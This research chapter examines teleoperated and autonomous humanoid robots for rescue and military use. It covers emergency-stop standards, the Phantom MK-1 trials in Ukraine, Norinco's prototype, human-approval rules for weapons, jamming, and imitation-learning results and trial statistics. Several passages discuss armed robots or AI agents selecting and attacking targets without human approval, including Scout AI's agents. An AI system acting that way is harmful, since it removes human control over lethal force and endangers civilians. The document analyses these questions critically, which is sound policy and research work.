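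| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a standing two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | It falls |
| 1 | Goes off after a controlled stop | It stays up only if it has first reached a posture that needs no balancing |
| 2 | Stays on after a controlled stop | It can keep balancing |

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, accepts only stop categories 0 and 1. The freeze that WPI-CMU used on its Atlas robot resembles category 2, because the arms stopped while the balance software kept running. It was a sensible protective stop, but it wouldn't count as an emergency stop under the standard.

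A humanoid could meet the requirement with a category 1 stop if it knelt or sat down before switching off. That takes time and clear floor space, and it depends on the same motors and software that may have caused the emergency. If a knee motor has failed, the robot may not be able to kneel safely. Someone trapped against a wall by the robot's arm may want the power off immediately, even if the robot then falls.

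A four-legged robot such as Centauro can stand without active balancing, but its legs may still fold when the power goes off unless brakes or the joints themselves hold them.

The standards for whole robots don't fit rescue humanoids well either. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things or help people walk, and its 2014 edition excludes robots for military or "public force" use. ISO 25785-1, which was still in preparation in 2025, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. Its industrial scope makes it more relevant to a humanoid in a warehouse than to one in a collapsed house, though rescue services could borrow its tests.

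A fire service would therefore have to specify tests of the stop in its own contract. It could require the maker to trigger the stop while the robot is standing, in mid-step, on stairs and carrying a load, and to measure how far the robot moves and where it lands. The crew also needs to know which button freezes the robot and which cuts the power, because pressing the wrong one could bring the robot down on a casualty.

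## Who controls a humanoid built for military use?

The military humanoids that reporters saw in 2026 still depended on people for much of what they did. The best documented are the Phantom MK-1, from the American company Foundation Future Industries, and a prototype from Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker. Reporters have controlled both robots by moving their own bodies, and both companies say their robots can also do some work alone. Unlike the Navy's firefighting SAFFiR, the Phantom is meant to use weapons eventually, and Foundation says a person will decide whether it fires.

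### Two Phantoms in Ukraine

The Phantom MK-1 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026), a Time magazine report, describes it holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle in late February. More than once during the magazine's visit, a Phantom collapsed, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (The Independent, Uganda, 2026), a reprint of the report with some additions. Also in February, Foundation sent two Phantoms to Ukraine, initially to support reconnaissance at the front.

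Most of the information about the trial comes from Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive. He told CNBC that the robots had shown they could pick up supplies, according to Thubron's *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, which also draws on CNBC, reports that the US government supported the tests and Ukrainian officials took part. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti već se testiraju u Ukrajini, naoružane verzije moguće do 2027*, a Croatian article based on a Euronews interview, adds scouting, mapping building interiors, and inspecting and securing a building to the list of tasks. In September Pathak said more modestly that the robots "move objects around", according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*.

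The trial also exposed serious limits. The MK-1 could carry only about 20 kilograms, wasn't waterproof and had too little battery life for large-scale use. These figures are uncertain. Hindustan Times gives a payload of 40 kilograms, and Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* reports that the robot Foundation showed the BBC had no battery. That robot also couldn't get up after a fall. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that field tests showed the next model would need this ability, stronger joints and longer endurance.

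A robot on a supply run needs to be able to get up after a fall. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of Foundation and former US Marine, told Time that Ukrainian troops are exposed to drones whenever they leave their shelters. If a robot carrying their ammunition falls in the open and can't get up, the troops have to either abandon the load or make the trip the robot was supposed to spare them.

Accounts also differ on whether the trial involved weapons. Pathak told the BBC that the testing in Ukraine included weaponisation, while a pilot programme with the US military was limited to handling weapons without firing them. Bug and InternetUA describe only non-combat work. Both versions could be true if the Ukrainian tests included carrying or holding weapons. None of these accounts describes a Phantom firing at anyone.

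The same accounts don't make clear whether a person or software controlled the robots' arms and legs. The MK-1 can be teleoperated directly. *Humanoid robots headed to war hands on with phantom mk1*, by Orrall, describes a CNET reporter controlling one in San Francisco with a virtual-reality headset and hand tracking. Foundation also says that its control software, Cortex, can pursue a goal such as moving supplies once it has trained on demonstrations. If an operator moved the arms in Ukraine, the trial mainly tested the robot's body and its link to the operator, whereas a trial run by Cortex would also provide some evidence about autonomy. Until it is known which was in control, "picked up supplies" can't be used as evidence for either teleoperation or autonomy.

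### Plans, and a promise with exceptions

Foundation's plans go beyond logistics. It was due to start tests with a US Marine Corps course in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors. Pathak expected tests of armed robots in 2027, according to Bug. He also wanted robots on the front line in Ukraine within 12 to 18 months, according to Thubron.

The company's earlier forecasts give reason to treat these dates with caution. It once aimed to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, a goal Pathak later called "pretty ambitious". By September it had deployed about ten and could make 300 to 500 a year. At the higher rate, 10,000 robots would take 20 years. The improved Phantom MK-2 was due in April 2026 but had still not entered production in November. InternetUA reports that Foundation ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late.

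Foundation's account of who would control the weapon has changed less. In November 2025 the trade publication Electronics360 reported the company as saying that people would operate the robots and decide whether to fire, while software handled tasks such as following a path. A year later the company still said a person should make the final decision on using force, although it didn't rule out armed versions for the US military.

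According to Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, however, Pathak thinks a robot might have to fire by itself to avoid a catastrophe, and that human authorisation matters less in some other situations. The first exception is hard to limit because somebody has to judge that a catastrophe is coming. An operator who can see enough to judge that can usually approve the shot too, so the exception matters mostly when the operator is cut off or too slow, and the software then has to make the judgement.

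Allowing a robot to fire alone in an emergency would also affect its design, because it would need software that can select a target and shoot. Human approval would then be a setting, much like the one that moved the valve-closing robot between levels 5 and 7. An army under pressure could change that setting without buying a new robot.

### The suit and the spokesman

In November 2025, China showed a humanoid that copied the movements of a person in a motion suit. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a review of more than 100 documents had found no armed humanoid in an operational unit. The review can't rule out a secret programme, but it is better evidence than promotional video.

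Norinco has described a humanoid called Fuxi that combines remote control with some independent work. According to Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), it can copy an operator's movements in real time and, on sentry duty, identify people and raise an alarm. Norinco developed the teleoperation system for humanoids weighing around 90 kilograms.

In early December the state broadcaster CCTV showed an armour-clad humanoid crawling and placing a dummy demolition charge at a Chinese testing ground. UA.News' *China unveils humanoid robot for combat support* names Norinco as the developer and calls the robot a prototype. In a separate demonstration, a reporter wore a motion suit and the robot copied her as she stretched out an arm, squatted, stood up and walked, according to Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat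 integration*. It seems to have copied her well, but she was standing next to it, so the demonstration didn't test how well she could control it from a delayed video feed inside a dark building.

Wang Xiaosen, a Norinco spokesman, said the robot's optical and radar sensors allowed it to navigate and patrol autonomously. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, judged only from the video that it still needed a person to help it avoid obstacles. The two claims are compatible if "patrol" means following a known route on clear ground. Song had less reason than Wang to exaggerate what the robot could do.

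The prototype was due to debut publicly at the Zhuhai air show, which 72news.ru's *Китай анонсировал премьеру человекоподобного робота-солдата* (2026) dated to 7–13 December. A patrol around unmapped obstacles with the suit switched off would test Wang's claim much better than another copied gesture. It was unclear whether China's military had placed any such robots with operational units, according to *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

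### Walking alone is different from choosing a target alone

"Autonomous" could describe several functions of an armed humanoid, and the public evidence about them is uneven:

| Function | Phantom MK-1 | Norinco's December prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Robot, with falls | Presumably the robot |
| Following a route | Robot, according to Foundation | Operator in the suit demonstration; robot on patrol, according to Norinco |
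| Moving the arms | Operator in a demonstration; Cortex after training, according to Foundation | Operator in the suit demonstration |
| Choosing a target | Person, according to Foundation | Not described |
| Firing | Person, with Pathak's exceptions | Not described |

Target selection need not be the last of these functions that robots master, because it requires a camera and a computer but not the ability to walk. In February 2026, the American company Scout AI gave its software an enemy vehicle's last known location. Seven AI agents, programs that take actions towards a goal, then sent out ground and air vehicles that found and attacked the target without further human intervention, according to The Independent (Uganda). An army could connect similar software to a humanoid that still falls when walking on level ground.

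Autonomous walking can also influence a decision that officially belongs to a person. When a sentry robot chooses its own route, it determines what its operator sees. If the robot then marks someone as an intruder, the operator begins assessing that person with the label already applied.

In the Chinese footage, the humanoid knelt and waved three four-legged "robot wolves" forward to signal that the way ahead was safe. One wolf was a small model designed to carry explosives for suicide attacks. The machines exchanged data through a communications node on the humanoid, so the wave may have been mainly for viewers. Still, a humanoid in this position could help start an attack without holding a weapon, and an approval rule that covered only the humanoid's own use of a weapon would not apply.

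Time pressure also makes human approval difficult. The Time report gives the example of a child with open scissors running towards a soldier, which a person would recognise as a minor threat. If the child starts 20 metres away and runs at 5 metres a second, they reach the soldier in four seconds. An operator who needs six seconds to see the danger and respond over a slow link would be too late to approve a shot.

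But the robot doesn't have to fire in this case, because waiting risks damage to a machine rather than a soldier's death. Foundation leases the Phantom for $100,000 a year, and protecting a machine at that price doesn't justify shooting a child. Designers could therefore prevent an armed humanoid from firing in its own defence. This argument is much weaker when the robot is protecting soldiers beside it, which armies will probably want it to do.

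### What the rules require

The main US policy is Defence Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Time report, Pentagon protocols let automated systems engage only with human approval, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, though many need a review by senior officials first.

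A human in the loop is one way to satisfy the directive, and a commander's decision about where, when and against what to send an autonomous weapon may be another. If a system can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, the directive requires it to stop or request input from the operator.

A company's promise can be stricter than the policy, but it holds only while the company and its customer keep to it. Anthropic, an American AI company, had a contract that barred using its technology in weapons that kill without human involvement. On 28 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. According to Time, the restriction matched existing policy, but the White House refused to be bound by it.

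No international treaty deals specifically with humanoids or autonomous robots on the battlefield, as Bug noted in July 2026. Existing humanitarian law still applies. It requires armies to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it protects people who surrender. In late January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot. A robot that chose its own targets would have to recognise a surrender reliably, including when the soldiers were wounded, half hidden or holding something.

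Governments have been negotiating rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations for several years. In the spring of 2026, the talks in Geneva focused on two tiers of rules. The first would ban systems that are inherently unpredictable or that target people using biometric data such as facial features. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting the area and duration of a mission and requiring a switch that lets a person intervene at any time.

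António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. More than 120 countries supported one, but the United States, Russia and Israel were reluctant. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one of these countries can block an agreement there. Nearly 60 countries have signed a separate, non-binding US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

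If the proposed stop switch cut all power to a humanoid, the robot would fall, possibly with a loaded rifle in its hands. A better switch would disable the weapon and leave the balance software running. The switch would also need a working communications link, which an enemy will try to cut.

### Does jamming make operators impractical?

Jamming is probably the best practical argument for letting an armed robot choose its own targets. A remote operator needs a radio link, and an enemy can drown out the signal. Without the link, nobody can approve a shot, so the robot is useless unless it can decide by itself. If one side permits that, the other may feel it has to follow. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, called this "a slippery slope".

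According to Time, some Ukrainian drones already attack soldiers without a human in the loop when jamming makes remote control impossible. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists robots that can cope with poor communications among the advances changing warfare.

Evidence from a ground robot contradicts the claim that jamming has made human operators impractical in general. *Україна випробовує гуманоїдних роботів Phantom MK-1*, a Ukrainian news report, describes an operator-controlled ground robot with a machine gun that did combat duty over 45 days and helped to hold a position in place of infantry. The account comes from the army corps that used the robot, and one success doesn't show how often control links fail.

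Distance and movement may partly explain the difference. A drone may fly far from its operator and has only moments to strike, while a ground robot guarding a position can stay near its crew. A humanoid could resemble either, depending on whether it stands guard or goes deep into a building.

A fibre-optic cable is the most direct protection against jamming. It doesn't carry radio signals, so an enemy can't jam it, and both sides in Ukraine use drones that unreel fibre behind them. The communications node on Norinco's humanoid can use fibre as well as 5G. But cables limited how far robots could go at Fukushima. Doors and rubble can also catch or cut a fibre, the humanoid may trip over it, and if it breaks, the robot loses contact just as it would if jammed. Fibre therefore suits a short trip into one building better than a long patrol.

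Jamming may also weaken a link without cutting it. Even a very poor link could carry an operator's approval, which takes only a few bits. The picture the operator needs to make that decision is far larger and may arrive late, as in DARPA's contest. The robot would still formally have a human in the loop, but that person might be approving an action based on an outdated picture.

Commanders could also set limits before the link fails, such as allowing a robot to attack only armoured vehicles, within one square kilometre, for the next 20 minutes. These limits can be reasonable on an empty road. They work less well when a robot must enter a building to reach a particular target without hurting civilians, the job in which Pathak thinks humanoids would be most useful. A limit on area doesn't distinguish a soldier from a resident in the same flat. According to Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid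 robot startups*, Foundation plans to work in front-line areas where civilians are out of reach, but armies often fight in towns before everyone has left.

The remaining option is for the robot to lock its weapon and then withdraw when it loses the link. It needs autonomy to walk, avoid obstacles and find its way back, but not to choose targets. The first edition of Directive 3000.09, from 2012, similarly required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves when communications failed.

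Withdrawal has a military disadvantage, because an enemy who knows the rule can drive robots back by switching on a jammer. It is also hard for current humanoids, since an MK-1 that fell on the way would have to stay there, with whatever weapon and data it carried. But the disadvantage is small for supply runs and reconnaissance, which a robot can continue without permission to shoot. So jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate walking and navigation. It is a plausible reason to automate targeting only where a robot has to keep fighting alone, and an army can choose not to send humanoids on those missions.

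An enemy may also break into a link instead of jamming it. Hijackers could turn a group of humanoids against their own side, according to the Time report. Autonomy would not necessarily prevent this, since the robot still has to take its mission from someone. A restart that only a verified operator could authorise would reduce the risk, but it would keep a jammed robot out of action for longer.

### Would they spare soldiers?

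LeBlanc says there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". The argument is serious because soldiers can die placing a charge on a door, checking a bunker or carrying ammunition across open ground, while a destroyed robot leaves no bereaved family. Robots also don't tire or panic, and a humanoid could use the weapons and vehicles an army already owns.

However, the fair comparison for a humanoid is often another robot. Ukraine carried out 7,495 ground-robot missions in January 2026, mostly to deliver supplies, according to Newsbomb's *Η Ουκρανία αναπτύσσει τα πρώτα πολεμικά ρομπότ στην ιστορία*. That is about 240 a day, while the Phantom trial involved two robots. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues that wheeled systems have decisive advantages in cost, endurance and survivability. A humanoid spares additional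 soldiers only on jobs that wheeled systems can't do, such as climbing stairs, opening doors and getting into low bunkers. No public demonstration has shown the MK-1 doing these jobs under fire.

Pathak also argues that humanoids could spare civilians. Instead of bombing a building, an army could send robots inside to reach the target. This could save many lives if the army would otherwise have dropped the bomb. But if it would otherwise have left the building alone because both a bomb and a raid were too risky, sending robots would add an attack. The benefit depends on which case is more common, and nobody has data on that yet.

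Critics worry about accountability. If a humanoid kills a civilian, the commander may blame the programmer, and the programmer may say the commander used the robot in the wrong place. Bonnie Docherty, who teaches human rights law at Harvard, thinks the legal and ethical concerns outweigh any benefits. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control says machines are not moral or legal agents and can't understand what they do.

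Accountability depends heavily on how an army divides control between the operator and the robot. Under direct teleoperation, investigators can identify who pulled the trigger and may have a recording of what that person saw, which is often more than they have after an infantry fight. If the operator only approved a target that software had found, investigators also need to know what the software displayed and how long the operator had to check the target. If the robot chose alone, a court can still consider whether the commander who sent it is responsible, but it is difficult to prove that the commander should have foreseen a particular error. A tamper-resistant record of commands, mode changes and images would help in all three cases, though it wouldn't address Asaro's objection to letting a machine decide at all.

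The other main objection is that robots could make governments more willing to use force. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," Kavanagh told Time. In the magazine's example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, sending or sinking an uncrewed submersible meant to break the blockade would feel less provocative than sending or sinking a warship, but the two acts could still lead to a larger war.

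LeBlanc, by contrast, thinks that large robot armies would cancel each other out and either deter war, as nuclear weapons do, or reduce it to an economic contest between machines. This assumes that the two sides have similar armies and that the losing side surrenders once its robots are gone. Neither assumption looks safe. LeBlanc himself called Ukraine "a complete robot war", yet Russia has still attacked the energy supply of Ukrainian cities and left people without heat.

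Human approval helps much more with accountability than with this objection. A government that expects none of its soldiers to die may be more willing to start a war, even if a remote operator authorises every shot.

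## Can teleoperation lead to full autonomy?

Many developers already use recordings of teleoperation to train humanoids to do short tasks by themselves, but nobody has shown that this method can produce a robot that rescuers could send into a disaster without an operator. When a person turns a valve through a robot, for example, the recording may let the robot turn the next valve unaided. The method works best when the robot repeatedly faces similar situations, which is rare at a disaster site.

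### From recordings to a policy

In *imitation learning*, a computer records a robot's sensor readings together with its operator's commands many times a second. Software then fits a *policy*, a function that turns sensor readings into commands, so that its commands match the operator's as closely as possible. Many recent policies also take a written instruction, such as "put the bottle in the box", and their developers call them *vision-language-action models*.

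Boston Dynamics trains its current Atlas this way. An operator wears a virtual-reality headset, with trackers on the chest and feet, and the robot copies the operator's movements and steps. Staff check and label the recordings, train one neural network on all the tasks together, and test it to help decide what to record next. The network predicts 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, and the robot usually carries out half of that before the network predicts again.

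Early versions couldn't recover when a part fell on the floor or a bin lid closed, because they had been trained only on examples of the task going well. The company recorded operators recovering from such mishaps and retrained the network on those recordings, without changing the program.

### Why small mistakes add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 99 per cent, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing it is

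0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. With 99.9 per cent success at each step, it rises to about 90 per cent.

The steps in a real task aren't independent, which often makes failure more likely. If the robot's hand drifts 2 centimetres to the left of a valve, its camera shows a view that may not be in any of the recordings, because the operators kept the hand centred. The policy then has no good example to follow, so its next command is more likely to be wrong too.

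Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would meet. If each step can cost at most 1, then

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

A policy can make a mistake at any of a task's T steps, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. If the chance of a mistake in familiar situations is ε = 0.001 per step, the policy could spoil up to 10 steps on average in a 100-step task, although it would average 0.1 mistakes if every situation were familiar. This is the worst case, and in many tasks mistakes spoil fewer steps.

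Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy controls the robot and gets into trouble of its own making. An expert then gives the correct action for each situation the robot reached, and the developers add these examples to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. The bound becomes roughly

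extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

where ε now measures mistakes in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a step or so, u is about 1 and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If the mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at 10. A hand beside a valve is the first kind of mistake, but a fall down the stairs is the second. DAgger therefore promises least for the errors that matter most on a humanoid.

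The simple calculation also gives a much higher success rate if the robot can recover from errors. If it notices every failed step and can retry once without having disturbed anything, each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, and the whole task succeeds 99 per cent of the time instead of 37.

### When the operator takes over

On real robots, an operator usually watches the policy work and takes over when it starts to fail. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding system that records the operator's corrections only while the operator has control. Its developers treat how often the operator intervenes as a sign of whether the policy needs more corrections.

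The need for people to take over can fall quickly. *Recova* (2026) reports that retraining on corrections raised a robot's average success from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent on small tasks such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box. When the robot was learning to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. In a later session with four workstations running at once, people were in control for 11 per cent of the total station time.

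Taking over a humanoid is harder, as *ROVE* (2026), from the Chinese company XPENG and several universities, shows. When XPENG's robot was about to fail, a supervisor paused it, and an operator in a headset tried to match the robot's posture before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time adjusting to the robot's position. This hesitation became part of the training data, so a policy trained to copy everything the operators did became hesitant too. It performed worse than a policy trained without the corrections.

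XPENG's team marked where each operator had finished adjusting and begun to make progress. It then trained a second network to estimate how well the task was going, so that the policy could favour the useful parts of a recording. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for wiping marks off a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for putting bread in a toaster.

The robot did not walk during these tasks. The team says that adding walking would also mean making interventions safe.

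### Seven hours of teleoperation

Where operators make their recordings matters a good deal. In *EgoHumanoid*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 to carry a pillow to a bed, put rubbish in a bin, move a toy between tables, and load a toy into a shopping cart. Operators recorded 100 episodes of each task in a laboratory, which took about 6.9 hours in total. People then did the same tasks without a robot in homes, in shops and outdoors, wearing a camera and motion trackers. These 1,200 recordings took about 13 hours.

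The team ran 20 trials per setting and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. The average scores were:

| Training data | In the laboratory | In other places |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation only | 59% | 31% |
| Teleoperation and human recordings | 78% | 82% |

The robot trained only by teleoperation did much worse outside the laboratory. The 82 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because people had already made recordings in the places outside the laboratory where the robot was tested. A separate test of the rubbish task took place somewhere that appeared in none of the data, and human recordings from three different places raised the robot's score there from 57.5 to 82.5 per cent. This is better evidence that the skill can transfer, though it covers only one task.

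The robot learned where to walk from recordings of people, but these were less useful for learning precise handling. Outside the laboratory, it completed the shopping-cart task in 5 per cent of trials with teleoperation data alone, in none with human recordings alone, and in 50 per cent with both. Turning a stiff valve probably requires similarly precise handling, so operators would still have to demonstrate it through a robot.

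### What will operators be for?

Joao Ramos of the HERMES project told Benson that teleoperation was a "shorter-term solution" compared with autonomous robots that could move as well as people. This comparison is about movement, and a robot that moved as well as a firefighter might still need a firefighter's knowledge. Ramos also said his system was meant to take the operator's expertise to a remote place.

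Minerva's Roger relies on the expertise of a remote specialist. Darvish and colleagues, including Ramos, called robots acting as avatars of human workers "the most reasonable solution" for dangerous sites because autonomous robots were still far from competent. That argument may no longer apply if autonomous robots become competent. Robert Griffin of IHMC also left room for progress. Humanoid.guide quotes him as saying that autonomous systems "don't know how to handle open-ended uncertainty yet".

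A better argument for keeping an expert permanently is that a person has to decide whether to vent a reactor when people may still be in the town, and has to answer for that decision. This argument doesn't depend on what robots can do, but it only requires a person to choose the goal, which they can do without steering the robot's arm.

Developers of learned policies tend to value teleoperation as a source of training data. In a statement published by Robotics & Automation News (2025), Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics recommended Atlas partly because it presents "the fewest barriers to data collection" for whole-body tasks. Russ Tedrake of the Toyota Research Institute, which worked with Boston Dynamics on Atlas's policies, said in a Toyota release that as models grow stronger, they need fewer demonstrations.

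If Tedrake is right, this use of operators may be the first to shrink. Developers can also record people directly. *Human-as-Humanoid* (2026) estimates that this produces demonstrations 4.8 to 7.2 times as fast as teleoperating a humanoid, and reports that the recordings were enough to teach a robot several tasks without any robot demonstrations of them. Shi and colleagues measured a smaller speedup, about 1.6 times on average, partly because pushing a cart around a shop takes a person nearly as long as it takes a robot.

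The *Los Angeles Times* article *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who works for the data company Encord, using mechanical arms to pour coffee into a mug and tip it back into the pot hundreds of times. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for recordings of this kind of work. The article also says that humanoids in use will need teleoperators to help when they get stuck. Demand for the coffee recordings should fall once robots can pour coffee, but demand for help will grow with the number of robots unless each one gets stuck less often.

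### Why disasters are hard to learn from

Household robots have far more examples to learn from than rescue robots. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that about 4,000 people send Micro1 more than 160,000 hours of video a month. The company's head of robotics data thinks robots will probably need "billions of hours". At the current rate, Micro1 would need more than 500 years to collect one billion. He sells this kind of data, so he has an interest in a high estimate, but even a thousandth of that would be far more than anyone has for disasters.

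Data from humanoids are also scarce. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a set of tools and data for training humanoids, includes about 9 hours of teleoperation on a real robot and 51.5 hours in simulation. Shi and colleagues estimate that a task that includes walking needs two to three times as many demonstrations as a similar task for a stationary robot. A walking robot rarely stops in exactly the same place twice, so it sees the object from a different angle each time, and rubble would add to that variation.

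Real emergencies add little to this supply of teleoperation data. They are rare, no two damaged buildings are alike, and the robots at Fukushima had tracks or wheels instead of legs. Records of failures would be the most useful, but they are also likely to be the worst. If a robot loses its link in a stairwell, the remote recording stops when the trouble starts, and if the robot is never recovered, the onboard copy is lost too.

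Many parts of a disaster are ordinary, however. Doors, stairs and handwheels exist in every industrial plant, and KHG already trains operators on mock-ups of them. If it recorded each exercise, including the mistakes and recoveries, it could gradually collect data that household videos lack. A robot trained on that data could plausibly turn most valves by itself. The data would help much less with unusual problems, such as recognising that a valve is jammed because the pipe behind it has bent.

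### Simulated doors and general-purpose models

Robots could train on rare situations in simulation instead of waiting for a disaster. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid in simulation to open doors, with no operator recordings of the task. They generated doors with different sizes, hinges, latches, materials and lighting. A first policy learned by trial and error, using information a real robot wouldn't have, such as the door's exact position. They then used DAgger to train a second policy that had only camera images and the robot's own sensors, with the first policy correcting it in place of a person.

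The team tested the resulting system, called DoorMan, on real doors it had not encountered before. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for expert operators using the same balance and walking software and 60 per cent for people with less than a day's experience. DoorMan was also about 23 to 32 per cent faster. The operators often misjudged the spring in the handle or the hinge because they had no good way to feel it, so better equipment might have closed the gap. Even so, the results seriously challenge the idea that autonomy has to come from teleoperation.

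*DoorMan* isn't yet ready for rescue work. The robot always started 1 metre in front of the door. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that *DoorMan* also ran on a desktop computer instead of the robot. In a reactor building, it would therefore have needed a good communication link, just as teleoperation does. The same paper notes that nobody had combined *DoorMan* with other skills to do a longer task.

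Simulation also covers only the differences its designers think to include. When Xue and colleagues left out variation in materials and lighting, success on new simulated doors was 5 to 20 per cent, compared with 81 to 86 per cent when they included all of it. Engineers can also simulate a door frame twisted by an explosion if they expect one, but *FetchMan* (2026) criticises DoorMan and a similar system for training in a narrow type of environment.

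General-purpose models are another answer to the shortage of data. Developers train them on many tasks, and often on several kinds of robot, then adapt them to a particular job. On six everyday tasks with a real G1, *Z-sight* (2026) reports that its own model succeeded in 44 of 60 trials (73.3 per cent), compared with 36.7 per cent for GR00T N1.7, another general-purpose model. In *Teleopit*, the same GR00T model put a bottle in a box in 19 of 20 trials, after training on 96 teleoperated examples of that task in the same setup. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show that one success rate is a poor guide to a model's performance elsewhere.

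*HITCH* (2026) instead gives a model that understands images and text a set of tools for operating the robot. After training on a few basic tasks, the model completed about half of a set of simulated tasks without any examples, and 95 per cent with five examples of each. This could be useful in disasters because a rescue team might be able to record five examples of a task in an afternoon. But the tests were simulated, and the model succeeded in only 2.8 per cent of episodes without the tool that measured the robot's surroundings. Smoke and dust could disable that tool on a real robot.

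### Who was in control in the video?

Learning from teleoperation makes demonstrations harder to interpret. Atlas's policy sends its commands through the same interface a human operator uses, so a viewer can't reliably tell from the robot's movements whether the policy or the operator is in control.

In a video Boston Dynamics published in 2025, Atlas folds robot legs and puts them on a shelf, moves face plates into a bin, then turns round and empties another bin into a truck. The company says that the video is uncut, that one policy controlled the robot throughout, and that a written prompt started each of the three parts. Atlas therefore chose its own movements but didn't decide when to start the next job. If a person sent the prompts, this was supervised autonomy.

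The company deserves some credit for mentioning the prompts, which the video alone might not have revealed. But it doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts, so the video shows only that Atlas can do the whole job at least once, not that it usually can.

To let buyers judge a demonstration, the maker should disclose:

- every operator input during the run, including typed or spoken prompts, and whether a person or a program sent them;
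- every intervention, such as a takeover, a pause or someone moving an object back into place;
- the number of attempts, with retries and failed runs included;
- prior knowledge of the site, such as maps, models of the objects and training recordings from the same room;
- any physical or computing support, such as the frame that kept the robot from falling in *HuGe* (2026) or the desktop computer that ran DoorMan.

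*Teleopit* comes close to this standard. It reports how often the operators succeeded, how many of their recordings were used for training, how many trials the robot then made, that the setup was the same, and that nobody intervened in the successful trials. Similar details would make it much easier to judge Norinco's claim that its humanoid can patrol by itself.

### How many clean trials?

Even a full disclosure of 20 successful runs can't show that a robot is safe. Suppose its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that would still give a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

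(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A robot therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it fails once, it needs about 4,750 trials in total.

The robot tests in this chapter of the research are far smaller. Applying the exact version of the same calculation to them gives these limits:

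| Test | Result | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| *Recova*, mahjong tile, fourth round | 0 takeovers in 7 | 35% |
| *Teleopit*, bottle into box, GR00T model | 1 failure in 20 | 22% |
| *ROVE*, bread into toaster | 4 failures in 30 | 28% |
| *Z-sight*, six everyday tasks | 16 failures in 60 | 38% |

These tests were a reasonable size for comparing training methods but much too small to support a safety claim, even for the easy conditions in which they took place.

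Running more trials takes time. *IronMind* (2026), a study of humanoid manipulation, describes testing on a real robot as slow and safety-critical. If one valve trial takes ten minutes, including reset time, 3,000 trials take 500 hours. If each trial took 65 minutes, the average for KHG's trainees on their mock nuclear mission, 3,000 trials would take 3,250 hours, or more than 400 eight-hour days. A significant change to the software could mean repeating all the trials.

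The trials also have to resemble the real job. Closing the same valve 3,000 times in a dry hall is good evidence of how a robot handles that valve in that hall. If the robot succeeds 150 times in each of 20 different buildings, there are still only 20 buildings' worth of evidence about how it would perform in an unfamiliar one. Even with a perfect record in all 20, it could still fail in about 14 per cent of buildings.

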